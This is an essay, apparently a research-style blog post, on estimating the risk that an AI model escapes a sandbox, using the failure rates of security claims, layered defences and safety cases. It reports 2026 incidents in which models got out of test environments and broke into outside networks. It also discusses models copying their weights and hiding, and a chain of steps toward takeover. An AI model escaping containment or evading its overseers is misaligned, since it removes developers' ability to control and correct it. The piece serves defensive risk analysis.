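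The collider has since run for years without harming anyone, but this hardly helps to settle the dispute, because almost every estimate of the risk, from 10⁻⁴⁰ to one in a thousand, implied that the Earth would probably survive. A reader commenting on *Evaluating Risks of Low-Probability High-Cost Events* (2009), a post on Schneier's blog, had predicted that a safe result would not show who had estimated the risk correctly.

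### From one in a million to one in forty

The sandbox estimate needs values for P(not A) and P(X|not A). The counts of failed security claims suggest some values for P(not A). About 25 percent of the ciphers that survived the first round of NIST's competition failed within five years, as did 36 percent of those that NIST then chose. Bernstein tested the more hopeful hypothesis that at most 10 percent of the ciphers in each group would be insecure, and the data contradicted it.

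Nobody has measured P(X|not A) for a sandbox, so suppose that it is 10 percent. With a 25 percent failure rate, the formula gives:

0.000001 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.02500075

The result is about 2.5 percent, or one in 40. A 10 percent failure rate would give 1 percent, and a 36 percent rate would give 3.6 percent. The expert's own figure hardly matters, because the result would still be about 2.5 percent if he had said one in a billion.

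If the model does escape, the odds, based on the same numbers, would be about 33,000 to one that the expert's argument was unsound rather than that the expert had reasoned correctly and been unlucky. Anthropic's incidents in 2026 fit this pattern, because the company wrongly believed that its tests had no internet access.

Even someone who distrusts this method should still raise their estimate of the risk substantially. Ord and colleagues suppose that their own argument has a 90 percent chance of being wrong. In the sandbox example, a reader who did the same would give 90 percent weight to the expert's estimate of one in a million and 10 percent weight to 2.5 percent. The result is about 0.25 percent, or 2,500 times the expert's estimate.

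### Which failures to count

The result depends on the assumed 10 percent and on the reference class, which is the group of past cases that supplies the failure rate. The table starts from the same one-in-a-million estimate and varies both.

| Source of the failure rate | P(not A) | Escape risk if P(X\|not A) is 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers, low estimate | 0.1% | 0.0002% | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.05% |
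| Microsoft's low ratings, upper limit | 5.3% | 0.005% | 0.05% | 0.5% | 2.7% |
| Bernstein's hopeful hypothesis | 10% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 5% |
| Ciphers that survived NIST's first round | 25% | 0.025% | 0.25% | 2.5% | 12.5% |
| NIST's choices among them | 36% | 0.036% | 0.36% | 3.6% | 18% |
| All NIST entries | 48% | 0.048% | 0.48% | 4.8% | 24% |

The figures vary too widely to support quoting 2.5 percent as the risk of an escape, since the highest is about 120,000 times the lowest. But even the lowest is twice the expert's figure, and most are hundreds or thousands of times higher.

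The figure for scientific papers comes from research on retractions that Ord and colleagues cite. It estimated that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 percent of papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals. This is a low estimate of how often papers are wrong, because many mistakes never lead to a retraction. But a commenter on *Evaluating Risks of Low-Probability High-Cost Events* objected that experts had checked the collider analyses far more carefully than they check an ordinary paper. The same would be true of a sandbox that several independent teams had examined.

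NIST's competition resembles AI containment in that the designs were new, their inventors made precise claims, and capable people were trying to break them. But Bernstein's count includes attacks that nobody could carry out, and an AI can escape only through an attack that works. If only demonstrated attacks count, 4 of the 28 designs NIST chose failed, or 14 percent, and the estimated risk of escape falls from 3.6 to 1.4 percent.

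The risk also depends on how long a test lasts. The 36 percent of ciphers that failed did so over nearly five years. At a steady rate, about 9 percent would have failed in a year and 0.18 percent in a week, so a week-long test would have an escape risk of about 0.018 percent, or one in 5,600. This estimate assumes that the attacker works at the speed of human researchers, but Claude needed only about 60 hours to find and check its attack on HAWK.

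### When the argument is wrong and nothing happens

Researchers can show that an attack works without anyone ever using it to breach a real system. Rowhammer and Spectre, for example, appear to have no publicly documented victims. A sceptic could fairly conclude that P(X|not A), the chance of escape if the security claim is wrong, is well below 10 percent. Suciu and colleagues found evidence of real attacks for about 4 percent of vulnerabilities. If P(X|not A) were also 4 percent and security claims failed 25 percent of the time, the risk of escape would be 1 percent.

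However, a Rowhammer or Spectre attacker must first get a program running on the victim's computer, whereas a contained model that can write and run programs can already do this. The sandbox is meant to stop the model from going any further. The lack of victims is therefore less reassuring for sandboxes than for ordinary computers, though this matters only if a model tries to escape.

Another commenter on Schneier's blog made a more general objection. If one paper in 10,000 is wrong, he wrote, publishing an argument that a pink unicorn will never impale him does not give him a one in 10,000 chance of being impaled. He is right, and the formula gives the same result, because P(X|not A) is practically zero when there are no unicorns. RHIC's safety analysis was also wrong without putting anyone in danger. But models at several companies got out of their test environments in 2026, so nobody can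 set P(X|not A) near zero for sandboxes by arguing that escapes don't happen.

### Whether layers fail together

Besides using a sandbox, a company can train the model not to attack anything, monitor what it does and physically disconnect it from the internet. If an escape requires all of these safeguards to fail, the risk may be much lower than the failure rate of any one of them.

How much several layers of safeguards reduce the risk depends on whether the layers fail independently. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give the example of ten layers that each fail 10 percent of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten layers fail together once in ten billion cases. If the layers always fail together, the risk stays at 10 percent, the same as with one layer.

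Even a small chance that all the layers fail together removes most of the benefit of having several. Suppose one flaw, such as a mistake in software that every layer uses, has a 1 percent chance of defeating all ten layers. The total risk is then at least 1 percent, a hundred million times what it would be if the layers failed independently. Adding another ten layers with the same flaw would not bring it below 1 percent.

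Dung and Mai compared seven methods of making AI systems behave well with seven conditions that might defeat them. Three methods that train a model on feedback shared almost all their weaknesses. Two others, debate and representation engineering, had only one clear weakness in common. Debate trains AI systems to expose each other's errors in front of a judge, and representation engineering alters the internal patterns that a model uses for concepts such as honesty. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and it covers training methods, not sandboxes. But a company could use the same kind of comparison to choose its layers of protection, because a mediocre layer with different weaknesses from the others may add more protection than a better one that fails in the same circumstances.

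The 2026 incidents don't show how well several layers would have worked, because OpenAI and Anthropic had relied almost entirely on the sandbox.

### Second chances and stronger attackers

Ordinary security can tolerate failure because researchers find flaws, manufacturers repair them, and criminals often have little time to use them. Companies also had a second chance after the escapes of 2026, because they could stop the tests and repair the environment.

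A more capable model might copy its weights to computers that the company did not control and then hide, and repairing the sandbox would not bring it back. None of the incidents in 2026 went that far. The number of past failures is therefore a poor guide to how much harm a future one would do, which depends on what the model could do once it was out. A 1 percent risk is tolerable if the worst result is an unexpected email to a researcher. Ord and colleagues make the same point when they write that an extra one-in-a-million risk deserves attention if a billion lives are at stake, but not if the danger is a house fire.

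The failure rates also mostly reflect attacks by humans. AI models have since found cipher attacks that people had missed, so claims about containing such models may fail more often than the older claims did.

A company could ask its best AI model to search a sandbox for flaws before any test. But the model it most needs to contain is usually its newest, which it cannot safely rely on until it has tested it, and an older model may miss flaws that the new one finds. Defenders do benefit from the limits on a contained model's time and computing power, and they can watch it and stop it, whereas the researchers who attacked NIST's ciphers could work for years without interference. Nobody knows whether these advantages outweigh the lack of a trusted model as capable as the new one.

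### Numbers without evidence

The philosopher David Thorstad has criticised a related habit among longtermists, who think our effects on the distant future should weigh heavily in decisions. Some of them take a strong claim about the future, give it a probability such as 1 percent without much new evidence, and multiply that by enormous stakes. Thorstad objects that anyone can do this for any claim. He imagines a future in which everyone is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols for ever, and says he would probably not object to giving it a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Because countless such stories are possible and most are incompatible with one another, most must have tiny probabilities, and the fact that someone has described one is no reason to give it 1 percent.

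His objection applies to the 10 percent in the sandbox example, which is a guess. The failure rates of ciphers come from counts, although of a different kind of claim. Commenters on Schneier's blog raised the same difficulty in 2009. One compared the paper to a chain of unknowable probabilities that could only produce an uninformative answer.

Ord and colleagues partly avoid the problem by working backwards, as they did for the collider. Suppose the expert's argument has a 25 percent chance of being wrong. For that possibility to add at most another one in a million to the risk, P(X|not A) must be at most one in 250,000. Anyone who still believes the original figure must believe that the model will almost certainly stay inside the sandbox even if the reasoning about the sandbox is wrong. That belief also needs evidence, and after 2026 it is hard to see where the evidence would come from.

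Thorstad's objection has more force against larger claims. To cause a global disaster, a model would have to get out, avoid detection, find somewhere to run, gain considerable power and use it destructively. If each of these five steps had a 10 percent chance once the earlier ones had happened, the chance of all five would be one in 100,000. All five might be easy for a very capable model, so the true figure could be much higher, but nobody can infer it from the failure rate of ciphers, because the record of failed security claims bears only on the first step.

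### Claims that escape is certain

The formula also applies to an expert who says a model will certainly escape. Ord and colleagues note that doubt about an argument lowers very high estimates and raises very low ones.

Suppose a pessimist is almost certain that a model will escape within a year. If such arguments fail 10, 25 or 36 percent of the time, and the chance of escape is again 10 percent when they do, the estimated chance of escape falls to 91, 77.5 or about 68 percent, respectively. Escape would still be likely, but the chance that the sandbox holds would rise from almost zero to between 9 and 32 percent, which could be enough to make better containment worth paying for.

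A failure rate for pessimists is harder to find. *Uncertainty in security* (2025) cites Herley's point that nobody can falsify the claim that a system is insecure. Bernstein describes a mathematical model in which attackers can break every cipher given enough time. A broken cipher appears to confirm the model, while an unbroken one can be dismissed as not having had enough attention yet. Someone who says that every sandbox will eventually fail can explain away any result in the same way.

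Warnings with a deadline can be wrong. In the two periods with published counts, the exploits predicted by 70 percent of Microsoft's highest ratings did not appear in time. Applying the same failure rate to the pessimist's near-certainty would reduce it to 37 percent. That reduction is too large, because Microsoft had called the exploits likely, not certain, but the record shows that experts' warnings need checking as much as their reassurances.

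One old argument that an AI would certainly escape confinement comes from the AI-box experiments, in which one person played a confined AI and tried to talk another into releasing it. According to *hardening against ai takeover is difficult but we should try*, the guard sometimes won, but not reliably enough to make a human guard a robust defence. These games are weak evidence about real models, and they don't suggest that escape is inevitable.

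### What would justify more confidence

An expert could make a claim more believable by claiming less. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines part of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. The conclusion of this part, that a model could not give criminals much help with cyberattacks, depended on all seven of its components holding. To be 95 percent confident in the conclusion, a company would have to be about 99.3 percent confident in each component. If it were 90 percent confident in each, its confidence in the conclusion would be only 48 percent.

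Barrett and colleagues suggest that developers might do better to make a weaker claim than "there is no risk", such as a specific limit on the chance of a specific amount of harm. For a sandbox, an expert could name the model, its tools and its computing budget, and list the assumptions, including that no cable or software service connects the sandbox to the internet. Someone else could then check each assumption. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), which describes the method Barrett and colleagues used, also recommends recording every doubt about the argument and how the developers dealt with it.

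A claim that an AI is contained should have an expiry date. *Security Science (SecSci), Basic Concepts and Mathematical Foundations* (2025) calls it the "best-kept secret of security" that all security claims have a lifetime, because each holds only for a stated system and a stated kind of attack. A containment claim might last 90 days, or until a model passes a hacking test that earlier models failed. After GPT-6 Astra broke into the Zero Energy network, for example, no company should have relied on a sandbox it had tested only with GPT-5.6 Sol.

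Even a mathematical proof needs testing against the real system. *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening* (2024) accepts that a formal guarantee may not hold in practice, but argues that each counterexample helps bring the proof and the system into closer agreement. The people looking for counterexamples should want to find them. Ord and colleagues propose that one team estimate the risk and another argue that the danger is real, with each criticising the other's work in turn. Barrett and colleagues say that some challengers should come from outside the company. In a sandbox test, the model must also try hard to escape, because a thousand runs without an escape prove little if it never tried.

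Small failures can expose a bad estimate before a large failure does. If an expert's reasoning implies that a model will reach a forbidden website once in 10,000 runs, but the logs show it doing so once in 500, the reasoning is wrong even if nothing has escaped. OpenAI had this kind of evidence before the break-in at Hugging Face.

Finally, experts should record their forecasts as numbers and let someone else check their calibration. Companies would have to publish the failed forecasts as well as the successful ones, or the selection effect would return.

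A few hundred scored forecasts can support a claim that the chance of escape is 1 percent, but they can't by themselves support a claim that it is one in a million. By the rule of three, that would take about three million independent tests without an escape. A company could instead build three barriers of different designs and test each about 300 times. If none failed, each barrier's failure rate would probably be below 1 percent, and three barriers that each failed 1 percent of the time would all fail together once in a million attempts if their failures were independent. But those 900 tests can't show independence, because they test each barrier separately. To find a shared flaw, the company would have to let the model attack all three barriers at once, and it would need about 3,000 such attempts without an escape to show that the combination fails less than once in a thousand.
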